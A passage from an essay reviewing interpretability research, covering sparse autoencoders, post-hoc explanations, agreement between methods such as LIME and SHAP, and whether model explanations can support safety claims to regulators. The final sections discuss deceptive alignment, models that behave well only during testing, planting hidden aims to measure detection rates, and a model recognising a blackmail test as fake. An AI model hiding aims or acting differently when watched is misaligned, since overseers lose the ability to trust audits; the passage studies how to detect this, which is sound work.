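Other results are more favourable. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) argues that the disappointing comparisons mostly involved concepts the researchers had already chosen, and that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Anthropic's 2026 work on a "global workspace" fits this idea, since its readout showed Claude treating a blackmail scenario as fake. However, the automated investigator in *AuditBench* did best with tools that only question the model.

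Practical tests don't settle whether an explanation is true. An explanation can be accurate but no help with a given task, and a simple probe can detect harmful requests without explaining anything. The negative results do undermine the argument that the usefulness of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is evidence that they have found the model's own concepts.

### Approximate explanations

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues for explanations that researchers fit to a finished model. Critics such as Cynthia Rudin object that these only approximate the model, and Ghassemi and colleagues warn that they give doctors false hope. Oh replies that scientists have always learned from simplified models, and proposes a standard called bounded factivity, under which an explanation may be inaccurate in some respects if researchers say where it simplifies and derive claims from it that others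 can test.

Oh's main example is a study by Klein and colleagues, who trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. Diabetes research has concentrated on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best model focused on two other cell types and on nerve tissue. The explanations also highlighted fat cells near the islets, which are clusters of hormone-making cells. The team then measured the distances directly and found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

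This is a convincing case for using such explanations to generate hypotheses. But the evidence for the finding comes from measuring the tissue, and it would be just as strong if the explanation had misdescribed how the model works. Measuring tissue can't test a claim about the model itself. Oh restricts the argument to models that help scientists study something else, and excludes generative models, including chatbots. Oh also concedes that the paper relies mainly on one case study and gives no measurable criterion for how inaccurate an explanation may be.

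Oh answers the remaining worry about false hope by arguing that human experts are also prone to confirmation bias, yet nobody concludes that we should ignore them. That is a good reason to test explanations before rejecting them, but it doesn't make an untested one more reliable. Oh accepts evidence that some popular general-purpose methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour, and recommends methods designed for a particular task.

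### When different methods agree

Schuster and Boge propose trusting an explanation only if different methods agree on it. Their examples include LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input, and SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Let X(z) and Y(z) be the explanations that two methods give for case z. Agreement means that

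d(X(z), φ(Y(z))) < ε,

where φ converts one method's output into the other's format, d measures the difference, and ε is a tolerance that suits the context.

Two methods that highlight the middle of every picture would always agree, so Schuster and Boge add that explanations of clearly different cases should usually differ. They also require each method to pass a similar test on its own before it is compared with another. Many saliency maps fail this test because they look much the same for trained and random networks. Even widely used methods may disagree, and Schuster and Boge cite research in which SHAP and LIME rarely agreed.

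Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two methods are each used to pick the one important component out of ten, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong components, both are right 49% of the time and they agree on a wrong component 1% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 98% of cases. Now suppose a shared flaw makes both pick the same wrong component 20% of the time, while their errors are otherwise independent and each is still right 70% of the time overall. When they agree, they are then right in only 75% of cases, slightly better than the 70% for one method alone.

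Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, and leave it to future experiments to determine how closely the two are related. Disagreement can also be misleading, because in a network with redundant paths, two methods may each find a different path that works.

### Explanations as evidence of safety

Suppose a company tells a regulator that its model is safe to release because researchers looked inside it and found no sign of deception. The regulator needs this explanation because watching how the model behaves may not be enough. Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures based on behaviour aren't robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while having other aims. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to an AI that recommends an investment. If the AI may have its own motives, its good record is a poor reason to follow the advice,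 so the user wants to know why it recommends the investment.

Safety claims are a difficult case for pragmatists. An explanation would be most valuable where a system's behaviour is uninformative, but in those cases pragmatists can't use behaviour to check the explanation. Success on proxy tasks helps only if those tasks resemble the real danger. So an explanation that supports a safety claim has to be true of the mechanisms that could cause harm, at least closely enough to predict what they would do in untested conditions.

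An explanation used to reassure should meet a stricter standard than one used to warn. A rough, possibly wrong explanation can be a good reason to investigate a model further, since a false alarm mostly wastes time. How reassuring a clean result is depends on how often the method misses real problems. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and the method never raises false alarms. A clean result lowers that chance to about 2% if the method detects 80% of hidden aims, but only to about 8% if it detects 20%.

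Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting hidden aims in other models. Even if they find all 30 planted aims, the method could miss nearly 10% of such aims (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), and it might miss more of those that arise by accident. The company should say which other mechanisms could produce the harm and which experiments ruled them out. If it can't rule one out, the release should be acceptable even if that mechanism is present.

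The claim must also cover what the company is releasing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that mechanistic explanations describe a model, whereas people use systems that may combine several models with search and other tools. A correct explanation of one model may therefore leave out how the whole system could cause harm. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of this research. A company could become falsely confident in an explanation that predicts every ordinary output correctly, if a model that behaves well only during testing would produce the same outputs.
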